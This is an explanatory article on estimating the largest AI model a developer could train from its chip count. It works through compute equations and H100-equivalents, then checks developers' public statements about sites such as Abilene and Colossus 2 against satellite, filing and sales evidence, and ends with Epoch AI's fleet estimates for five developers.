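# Estimating the Largest Trainable AI Models from the Number of Available Chips

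## What links a number of chips to the size of a model?

Training a large AI model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rarely publish how much computation a training run took or how large the finished model is, but the chips are harder to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus, the world's leading system in March 2025, held 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and drew about 300 megawatts of power. Outside analysts therefore use the number of chips to estimate how much computation a developer could put into one run, and then the largest model that this computation could train. This estimate is an upper limit, and the developer may train a much smaller model.

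A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. The model takes in text as tokens, which are each about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. After each batch, the training software adjusts the parameters to make the predictions slightly better. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Analysts measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. They write large totals in shorthand, where 1e25 means a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

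### From chips to computation

The processors that do this work are accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. They have circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices and very fast memory close by. Each has a peak speed in FLOP/s, operations per second, and the first equation scales that speed up to a whole run:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

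Every factor in this calculation is easy to get wrong. Public chip counts are often ambiguous, and a careless reader can double the peak speed by accident. Nvidia lists its H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, but marks the figure with an asterisk. In a footnote to an earlier data sheet, Nvidia (2024) states that the starred speeds assume sparsity and are half as high without it. Sparsity is a hardware feature that skips part of the work when half of a model's parameters are zero in a fixed pattern. Estimates of training normally leave it out, so the usable peak is about 989 trillion FLOP/s, or 9.9e14. Pilz and colleagues follow the same convention when they rate whole systems, adding up the advertised peak without sparsity over all the chips. For Colossus, that comes to 2.0e20 FLOP/s.

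The number format matters just as much. The H100's peak in FP8, an 8-bit format, is twice its peak in BF16, so an analyst has to know or guess which format the developer used.

No cluster runs at its peak speed for long. Chips wait for data from their own memory and from each other, and some steps cannot begin until others finish. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a typical utilisation of 20% to 60% for language models and a length of two to four months for a modern frontier training run.

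### From computation to parameters

The second equation links the same total to the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) and can be derived by counting operations. Training has a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and a backward pass, in which the software works out how to improve the model. Nearly all of the forward pass is matrix multiplication, in which each parameter is multiplied by one incoming number and the product is added to a running sum. This takes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations per parameter for every token.

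The backward pass makes two calculations in each layer of the network. It calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed, which the software uses to adjust the parameters. It also calculates how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which the software uses to work out the adjustments for the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 operations to the forward pass's 2, for a total of 6.

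This count omits the arithmetic a language model does to compare each token with the others in its context, the stretch of text it is working on. This step, called attention, takes arithmetic that involves no parameters. Kaplan and colleagues put the forward pass at 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width operations per token, where N is the number of parameters and width is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. Since N is about 12 × layers × width² in a standard design, the ratio of the second term to the first is the context length divided by 12 times the width. A model with a width of 16,000 and a context of 8,000 tokens therefore needs about 4% more arithmetic than 2N. With a context of 131,000 tokens, the same model would need nearly 70% more.

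The simple rule still works because developers have mostly kept long contexts to a small part of training. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on texts of 131,000 tokens for about 5% of its training, and on texts of around 8,000 tokens for most of the rest. For that model, Erben and colleagues got 3.8e25 FLOP with the rule and 4.06e25 FLOP with a detailed count, a difference of about 6%.

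The equation counts only active parameters to account for mixture-of-experts models. A dense model uses all of its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its layers into separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to just a few of them. The other experts do no computation for that token, so their parameters are left out. A chip count can therefore limit the active parameters without limiting the total. If a model has eight times as many total parameters as active ones, using the total in the equation overstates the training compute eightfold.

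### 100,000 H100s for 100 days

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s in BF16 at 40% utilisation for 100 days. The chips' combined peak is 100,000 × 9.9e14 = 9.9e19 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the cluster delivers about 4.0e19 FLOP/s. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run uses about 3.4e26 FLOP.

That total fixes only the product of parameters and tokens, so to get a size, the forecaster has to assume how many tokens the developer will use per parameter. A common starting point for dense models is 20, though choosing the right number is a complex question. With N parameters and 20N tokens, the second equation becomes 3.4e26 = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². Solving for N gives about 1.7e12, so the cluster could train a dense model of about 1.7 trillion parameters on about 34 trillion tokens.

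Because model size grows with the square root of training compute, errors in the inputs shrink in the estimate. Doubling the chips, or mistakenly using the throughput figure with sparsity, raises the estimated size by a factor of only 1.4. If utilisation ranges from 20% to 60% and the run lasts 60 to 120 days, training compute varies by a factor of six, but the size varies by a factor of about 2.5, from about 0.9 to 2.3 trillion parameters.

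| Change to the example | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4e26 | 1.7 trillion | 34 trillion |
| 20% utilisation | 1.7e26 | 1.2 trillion | 24 trillion |
| 60% utilisation | 5.1e26 | 2.1 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 200,000 chips | 6.8e26 | 2.4 trillion | 48 trillion |
| 39 tokens per parameter | 3.4e26 | 1.2 trillion | 47 trillion |

The last row uses the ratio of tokens to parameters from Llama 3.1 405B. That model's training compute of 3.8e25 FLOP and 405 billion parameters imply about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. Meta's choice of ratio has the same effect on the estimated model size as halving the utilisation, and it can't be inferred from information about chips.

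The example is close in scale to real training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that xAI used 4.6e26 FLOP to train Grok-3 (February 2025) and about 5e26 FLOP to train Grok 4, the largest run it had on record in mid-2026.

### Working from hardware or from the model

Either equation can estimate training compute on its own, and the choice depends on what the analyst knows. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and others, 2022) covers both methods. Its hardware example is iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's early image model Image GPT. OpenAI reported that training it took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. Multiplying that time by the V100's peak of 1.25e14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30% gives 8.1e21 FLOP. If a developer instead publishes the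 model's design and the amount of training data, the analyst can count the operations without considering the hardware.

Sevilla and his co-authors prefer to count operations where they can, because utilisation is hard to guess from outside. They also ran both methods on a handful of models with enough published detail, and the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. A forecaster has only the hardware method, because a model that does not exist yet has no published parameters. The comparison suggests that this method does not produce large errors when its inputs are sound. But the developers themselves supplied the inputs for those models, and a forecaster who also has to infer the chip count and the length of the run should expect to do worse.

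Epoch AI used both methods in its list of models above 1e25 FLOP, which dates from about mid-2025. It estimated training compute from parameters and tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, and from hardware and training time for Grok-3. Either method can also be used to check the other. Llama 3.1 405B trained on 16,384 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would have needed about 68 days to reach 3.8e25 FLOP. That fits the usual training time of two to four months. For many closed models, Epoch AI had neither kind of information and inferred training compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

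Regulators need the same number. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its provider, once its training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers use either method, or any other, so long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The annex gives the hardware formula as C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the duration, H the peak speed and U the utilisation. One of its examples is a language model that used 370,000 hours of H100 time. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s without sparsity and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the estimate is 6.5e23 FLOP. The 30% margin is much narrower than a factor of 1.7, but a provider can look up its own utilisation instead of estimating it.

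The annex also misstates when the formula 6 × parameters × tokens applies. The Commission offers it for "large" dense models, which it defines as those with a number of parameters well above a twelfth of the context length. The condition in Kaplan and colleagues' paper concerns the model's width instead. A model with one billion parameters would meet the Commission's definition even with a context of a billion tokens, where attention would take far more computation than everything else.

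Erben and colleagues, a group that includes Heim and Sevilla, recommend the hardware method for regulation, although the 2022 article favoured counting operations. One reason is that a cloud company can help confirm how many chips a customer used and for how long, without the developer revealing its model's design or data. Another is that the method works for any training technique, since it simply counts what the chips did. However, it cannot separate one use of the chips from another, which the Commission's definition sometimes requires. The definition includes computation used to generate private synthetic data for training, even data the developer later discards, but lets providers leave out failed experiments and safety evaluations.

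The cluster in the example would pass the EU's regulatory threshold of 1e25 FLOP in under three days. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

### Three different ceilings

"The largest model a company can build" can mean any of three limits, and arguments about AI scaling often switch between them. The two equations give the first limit, the largest model the chips could train in the time available.

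A second limit is the largest model worth training. One huge run uses money and chips that could go to experiments, later stages of training or serving customers, so a larger model has to be enough of an improvement to justify the expense. In 2025 the improvement was sometimes hard to see. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The article also reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pretraining to stay on the earlier trend, but OpenAI used less than it had for its previous model. A forecast of GPT-5's size based on OpenAI's chip count would have been far too high. This limit can also rise without new chips, when researchers find a training method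 that makes better use of scale.

The third limit is the largest model that a developer can serve to users at a usable speed and price. Users need quick answers, so a served model's parameters have to sit in the fast memory of a small, tightly linked group of chips, whereas training can spread a model across tens of thousands. At one byte per parameter, the 1.7-trillion-parameter model from the example takes up 1.7 terabytes. A server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes of fast memory, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 newer GPUs that can work almost as a single chip, has 13.4 terabytes. The forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* connects this hardware to the modest size of the models of 2025. It estimates that GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are smaller than the best size for even 2024's training compute, and predicts that the new racks will make models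 of that best size easy to serve during 2026. The developers have not published the sizes of these three models, so the comparison rests on outside estimates.

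## How are public statements turned into a count of chips?

Calculating training compute means multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time, but developers announce their chip counts loosely. xAI's *Our gigafactory*, the company's page about its Colossus cluster in Memphis, lists both 200,000 and 180,000 H100s for what appears to be the same cluster. A 10% gap hardly matters in a forecast, but other ambiguities can double a count or worse, and product names cause some of the largest.

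### What counts as a GB200

In late 2024 Nvidia began selling its Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper chips such as the H100. The first main Blackwell GPU was the B200. Strictly, a GB200 is a module that joins two B200s to one Grace CPU, and a GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 36 modules, or 72 GPUs. But people in the industry also use "GB200" for a single GPU inside such a system. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres, "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 GPUs. Counting modules instead would give 100,000 GPUs, and counting racks would give 3.6 million.

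*xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) lists about 30,000 "GB200 NVL72" and roughly 200,000 Hopper GPUs for the first Colossus. An NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs, so 30,000 racks would hold 2.16 million GPUs and need about 4.5 gigawatts. The whole site drew about 300 megawatts, so the 30,000 must be a count of GPUs.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Each packaged GPU contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales estimates interprets Huang's figure as a count of dies, which would mean that Nvidia had shipped 3 million packaged GPUs.

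### Converting to H100-equivalents

A developer's fleet, meaning all the accelerators it can use at every location, usually mixes several kinds of chip. Analysts put them on one scale with H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same combined peak speed on 8-bit numbers:

H100-equivalents = chips × 8-bit peak FLOP/s per chip ÷ 1.979e15

Each GPU in a GB200 system counts as 2.53 H100e, Google's TPU v7 as about 2.3, and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66. Both speeds in the formula have to leave out sparsity, so an analyst who copies the Blackwell speed straight from Nvidia's data sheet gets twice the true answer. The naming problem can then double it again. An announcement of "100,000 GB200s" allows four results:

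| Reading of "100,000 GB200s" | GPUs | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, speed without sparsity | 100,000 | 253,000 |
| GPUs, speed with sparsity | 100,000 | 506,000 |
| Two-GPU modules, speed without sparsity | 200,000 | 506,000 |
| Two-GPU modules, speed with sparsity | 200,000 | 1,012,000 |

Two different assumptions lead to 506,000, so readers can't tell from a published total in H100e which one its author made. Power is a better guide because it doesn't depend on the speed listed in the data sheet. A GPU in a GB200 system accounts for about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment without cooling and other building loads. A site with 100,000 of these GPUs needs about 210 megawatts of IT power.

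The H100e unit is based on 8-bit speed, so a forecaster who expects a 16-bit training run should count half that speed, 989 trillion FLOP/s, for each H100e.

Peak speed is also a poor measure of how many users a fleet can serve, because serving depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's figures, one GPU from the GB300, the upgraded version of the GB200 system, equals eight H200s on an index of capacity for serving AI agents, but only about 2.5 in peak 8-bit speed. H100e is the more useful unit for training, because the hardware equation multiplies peak speed by utilisation.

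### Abilene's missing GPUs

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, was the first site of its Stargate building programme. Crusoe develops the campus and Oracle owns the chips. Crusoe's first announcement seemed to promise 100,000 GPUs in each building and also mentioned 200 megawatts. Readers checked the two numbers against each other, and this reading looked sound because 100,000 GPUs need 200 megawatts at about 2 kilowatts each.

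The original figures of 100,000 GPUs and 200 megawatts per building were about twice as high as they should have been. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a dated record of the site, lists about 50,000 GPUs and 103 megawatts of IT power for each of eight buildings. In September 2026, Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk told investors that the six buildings delivered so far came to 618 megawatts, or exactly 103 each. The original figures fit the first two buildings combined. The early check could not have caught the mistake because the ratio of power to chips is the same for one building as for two.

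The chip counts in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, imply 50,400 GPUs per building, or 700 racks of 72. All eight buildings would then hold about 403,000 GPUs, equivalent to 1.02 million H100s.

Abilene also shows that planned, finished and operating capacity can differ widely. In satellite images from 24 March 2026, the third and fourth buildings looked complete. On 22 April, Oracle said that 200 megawatts were operating, only two buildings' worth, and Epoch AI dates the start of the next two to late May. Epoch AI counts the last two buildings, a quarter of the site's estimated capacity, as operating from 1 November 2026. Oracle gave no date for them, and Epoch AI reached its date by assuming they would take as long to fit out as an earlier building had. Plans are even weaker evidence. OpenAI meant to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but then decided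 to put that capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

### Colossus 2 and the 550,000 GPUs

On 19 January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, xAI's second site in Memphis, had reached one gigawatt. Its advertised size was 550,000 Blackwell GPUs. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI's analysts had found only about 350 megawatts of cooling in a satellite image. That could support at most about 170,000 of these GPUs. Musk's two numbers were consistent, since servers for 550,000 GB200 GPUs draw about one gigawatt, but the site had not yet reached that size.

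Better evidence came from a securities filing. SpaceX had acquired xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and in 2026 it filed an S-1, the document a US company submits before selling shares to the public. A company faces legal liability for false statements in an S-1, which makes it stronger evidence than an executive's announcement. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* combines the chip counts in that filing with dates from satellite images:

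| Date | GPUs | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to January 2026 | 110,000 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | about 580,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |

The first row shows how much interpretation even a filing needs. SpaceX listed "approximately 110,000 GB200 processors" and 210 megawatts of "compute power". If the processors were two-GPU modules, each GPU would get less than a kilowatt, about half of what it needs, so SpaceX must be counting single GPUs. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the GPU servers alone and multiplies the 210 megawatts by 1.14 to account for other IT equipment, which gives 239 megawatts.

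The last row comes from Epoch AI's current totals for the site, and its GPU count is those totals divided by 2.53. On these estimates, Colossus 2 had about a fifth of the advertised GPUs when Musk made his claim, and passed 550,000 between June and November. The exact month is unclear because the database can lag too. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed the site at 946 megawatts on 6 November. SpaceX's own later figures also contradict the January claim, putting the combined capacity of both Colossus sites at 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March.

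The original number kept circulating anyway, and readers can mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. For example, Cleanview, which tracks data centres and their power supplies, gives roughly 550,000 GPUs for Colossus 2 next to a satellite image from May 2026, when the site probably had far fewer.

### Counting from sales

Often nobody announces a chip count, so analysts start from the seller's accounts. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, and the total for the nine months to October 2025 was $111 billion. Epoch AI subtracts the few per cent that comes from software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using executives' comments to investors, and divides each model's share by its average price. It assumes that GPUs in GB200 systems cost $33,000 to $42,000 each, so $10 billion of sales would mean between 240,000 and 300,000 GPUs.

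The method gives 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold outside China by October 2025, compared with Huang's total of 4 million, and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs, compared with his 3 million. The 15% shortfall for Blackwell could mean that the method assumes prices that are too high or assigns too much of the revenue to Hopper. Sales of other chips are harder to estimate. For Google's TPUs, the group works from the revenue of Broadcom, which helps design them and arranges their manufacture. The group is least sure of its estimates for Amazon's Trainium. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of a typical 90% interval is about twice the lower end.

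These counts are of chips sold, and a sold chip may sit in a warehouse or a half-finished building. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips start work between half a quarter and two quarters after they are sold, though there is little direct evidence for the delay. The cloud company CoreWeave once reported that installation took about three months, and it had cut this to weeks by late 2025. Overheating racks delayed many early GB200 systems by months. The delay matters because sales grow fast. If the stock of chips triples every year, a three-month delay means that only about 75% of the chips sold so far are running.

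The next step is to divide the chips among their buyers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-ownership estimates does this using analysts' research, company statements and financial filings. Forecasters made rougher estimates at the end of 2024. Meta had said it would finish the year with the equivalent of 600,000 H100s. Estimates of each customer's share of Nvidia's revenue suggested that Microsoft had 25% to 50% more, or 750,000 to 900,000. For Google, forecasters had to guess its spending on TPUs, and they arrived at 1 to 1.5 million. Epoch AI's documentation currently estimates that Google had 1.36 million at that date, which falls within the forecasters' range, although the newer method draws on some of the same kinds of evidence.

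### Counting from cooling equipment

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a large AI data centre usually removes it with rows of fans outside the building or on the roof. Analysts at Epoch AI buy high-resolution satellite images, identify the type of cooling equipment, and count the units and the fans on each. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products supplies the capacity of each unit. Two divisions then lead to a chip count:

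IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The server overhead adds each chip's share of the processors, memory and networking around it. The IT overhead, usually 1.14, covers the computing equipment outside the AI servers. For a building at Abilene, the server power per GPU is about 1,833 watts, so the second formula gives 103 million watts ÷ (1,833 watts × 1.14), or about 49,000 GPUs.

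Permits can confirm or correct estimates made from images. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and used the model to estimate 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 megawatts. In the United States, developers normally need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the application gives the number and size of the generators and sometimes includes blueprints. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly install fewer generators than that would require. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six separate estimates of total power per building, from 139 to 190 megawatts including cooling, and settled on 147.

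Product specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be up to twice or as little as half what the cooling model predicts, because the same unit can run at different settings. Where another estimate of a site's power existed, the predictions fell between 77% and 118% of it, but the analysts had tuned the model on those same comparisons, so it may do worse on new sites. A further analysis found that 80% of the group's IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

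Converting a site's power into a chip count also requires knowing the type of chip. A hundred megawatts can run about 69,000 H100e if the chips are H100s, or about 121,000 if they are in GB200 systems. When nobody has disclosed what a site contains, Epoch AI assumes it holds the chips its owner was buying about a quarter earlier. That assumption can be badly wrong. In November 2026, the group cut its estimate for a Huawei site at Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e after deciding that most of the chips were older or weaker models than it had assumed. Its estimate of the site's power fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts.

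### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its total capacity over time. It reported that capacity as power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure into a number of chips as follows.

The analysts first consider what kind of power OpenAI meant. They assign a 90% chance that the figure is IT power, which companies in the industry usually quote. If it also included cooling and other building loads, the fleet would be just over a million H100e, which they consider surprisingly low. They also allow for rounding and some error in OpenAI's number, with a slight upward lean. After these adjustments, the central estimate is 1,950 megawatts.

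OpenAI has not disclosed which chips use that power. It mostly rents Nvidia GPUs on multi-year contracts, so the model assumes that each year's new power was divided among Nvidia's chips in proportion to Nvidia's sales of each, after the deployment delay. An H100 or H200 needs 1,275 watts of server power, or 1,453 watts with the IT overhead, which gives 688 H100e per megawatt. A GPU in a GB200 system needs 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e, which gives about 1,210 per megawatt. OpenAI would have had 1.34 million H100e if all its chips were Hoppers and 2.36 million if all were Blackwells.

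The estimated mix is about three Hoppers to every two Blackwells, which averages 945 H100e per megawatt, so 1,950 megawatts corresponds to 1.84 million H100e. This simplified calculation leaves out the older A100s that OpenAI presumably still had, which provide less compute per megawatt. The full model includes them and gives a median of 1.74 million H100e, or somewhat more than a million physical GPUs.

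The interval comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Ninety per cent of the results lie between 1.25 and 2.19 million. Rounding adds almost nothing to the interval's width. The overhead factor, which could be anywhere from 1.00 to 1.35, adds far more, and so does the deployment delay, because a longer delay means that fewer of the chips added in 2025 were Blackwells. The estimate probably excludes the chips on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own customers, and counting them could raise it by as much as 25%.

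Spending provides a second route:

H100-equivalents = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

For Anthropic at the end of 2024, Epoch AI puts the spending rate at $3.58 billion a year and the price at $1.95 an hour, which gives about 209,000 H100e. The spending rate has to be estimated, because the press reports totals for whole years and a fast-growing company spends much more in December than in January. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If its spending grew smoothly, it was spending at a rate of about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. The spending model's median of 1.64 million H100e would then imply a price of about $1.70 an hour, which is plausible for large contracts.

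The two medians differ by only 6%, but that closeness is partly luck. The spending model's interval runs from 1.14 to 2.41 million, and the same two methods gave 506,000 and 384,000 for the end of 2024. The agreement is still some evidence for the estimates, because misreading "gigawatts" in the power method or using a wrong price in the spending method would affect only one of them.

### The other four developers

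Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025, published that September:

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Disclosed power |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A rival's estimate of its power |
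| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Known sites |

Google DeepMind's interval is wide because two large uncertainties multiply. The model starts with the roughly 5 million H100e of chips that Google owned and estimates that 69% were running, which leaves 3.4 million. Google DeepMind had only part of those. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI computing went to its cloud business in 2025. Some of that half ran Google DeepMind's models for business customers, and some of the other half went to advertising, search and other products. The model assigns Google DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall, which comes to about 1.58 million H100e.

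Google has published neither of those two shares, and Epoch AI acknowledges that they involve significant guesswork. The overall share could be anywhere from 32% to 67%, which alone can double the answer. The number of running chips is also uncertain and could be anywhere from 2.6 million to 4.6 million. The estimate for Meta has the same weakness, because Meta's advertising and recommendation systems use a large, undisclosed part of its chips. Relative to its median, Meta's interval is even wider than Google DeepMind's.

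The estimate for Anthropic starts from a leaked OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's power at 1.4 gigawatts, a number OpenAI had a reason to understate. The estimate also has to allow for Trainium2 chips, which probably drew about half of that power and deliver less computation per megawatt than Blackwells. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 suggests a lower figure, because it was only 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo implies about three quarters of OpenAI's power. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could explain some of the gap. The higher figure gets some support from a single Amazon campus in Indiana, where the analysts count about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, and Anthropic rented other chips elsewhere.

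SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all of its chips were at two well-documented sites. Colossus 1 had about 276,000 H100e and Colossus 2 had 278,000, and the model adds 61,000 for rented capacity. The median in the Epoch AI documentation is 635,000, slightly higher than the sum of these figures, to allow for the chance that part of the next Colossus 2 cluster was already running.

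All five figures are now a year old, and control of some chips has since changed. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. An analyst who credits SpaceXAI with every chip SpaceX owns and also adds the rented chips to Anthropic's total counts about 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1 twice.

Filings sometimes put an upper limit on what a customer has paid under such a deal. Meta signed a contract with CoreWeave worth about $2.3 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave reported revenue of $2 billion and disclosed that only two customers each accounted for more than 10% of it. Those were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta therefore paid at most $200 million that quarter, about a third of the contract's full rate, so most of the promised chips were probably not yet in use.

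### The world's stock

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold 20.2 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. The five developers' medians add up to 6.1 million, or about 30% of that. The stock roughly tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024.

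H100s make up a shrinking share of the total. In 2023 and 2024, H100s and H200s brought in about 80% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue. The 4.3 million of them sold by October 2025 account for about a fifth of the 20.2 million H100e at the end of that year. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied about half of the world's peak 8-bit capacity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the H100 had fallen below 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, but that figure covers only new sales, and most of the older chips are still running.

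Analysts have traced fewer than half of the world's chips to specific sites. An earlier dataset by Pilz and colleagues covered 10% to 20% of capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) began with 13 sites and about 15% of capacity. The database now includes 99 sites, and by 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%. The 90% interval for that share runs from 30% to 79%, because both the capacity at the sites and the world total are estimates.

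Adding up known sites doesn't give a developer's total chip count, because some sites are unknown and cloud companies often keep secret who rents theirs. Missing sites are less of a problem for estimates of the largest sites, because Epoch AI looked for those first and thinks it unlikely that many larger ones remain undiscovered.

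## How much of a fleet can work on one training run?

A developer with a million chips almost never uses them all to train one model. Some chips run models that answer users' questions, while others run experiments or generate attempts at tasks for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model's better attempts. The developer may also rent chips to other companies, even competitors. Calculating training compute from the whole fleet therefore gives an upper limit that developers are unlikely to come near, so forecasters need a way to choose a smaller number of chips.

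### Serving, experiments and final runs

OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and R&D, which includes research and training, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, R&D had received a larger share. Anthropic uses more of its compute for R&D than for serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Serving had taken up to 44% a year earlier, so one year's share is a poor guide to the next year's.

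Most of the R&D share doesn't go into released models either. Before a final training run, which produces the model that the company releases, researchers test ideas at smaller scales, generate synthetic data and train models that nobody outside ever sees. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that had disclosed their R&D compute bills when they went public:

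| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies did not publish the cost of their final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it for the Chinese developers from each model's training compute, an assumed utilisation and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which might have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu warn that these are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs and waiting, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending. Spending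 is still the more useful measure for dividing up a fleet, because it reflects how long the chips were occupied.

The final training run doesn't always grow with the fleet. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* projected that OpenAI's R&D compute spending would rise to about $9 billion in 2025, the year of GPT-5's smaller run. The extra money probably went to experiments.

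### Colossus 1 goes to a competitor

Anthropic rented Colossus 1 in May 2026 because it needed chips to serve users. It had been limiting how much its customers could use Claude, and it announced looser limits together with the deal, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). The cluster, which was famous for training another company's models, would now mostly be used to serve Anthropic's.

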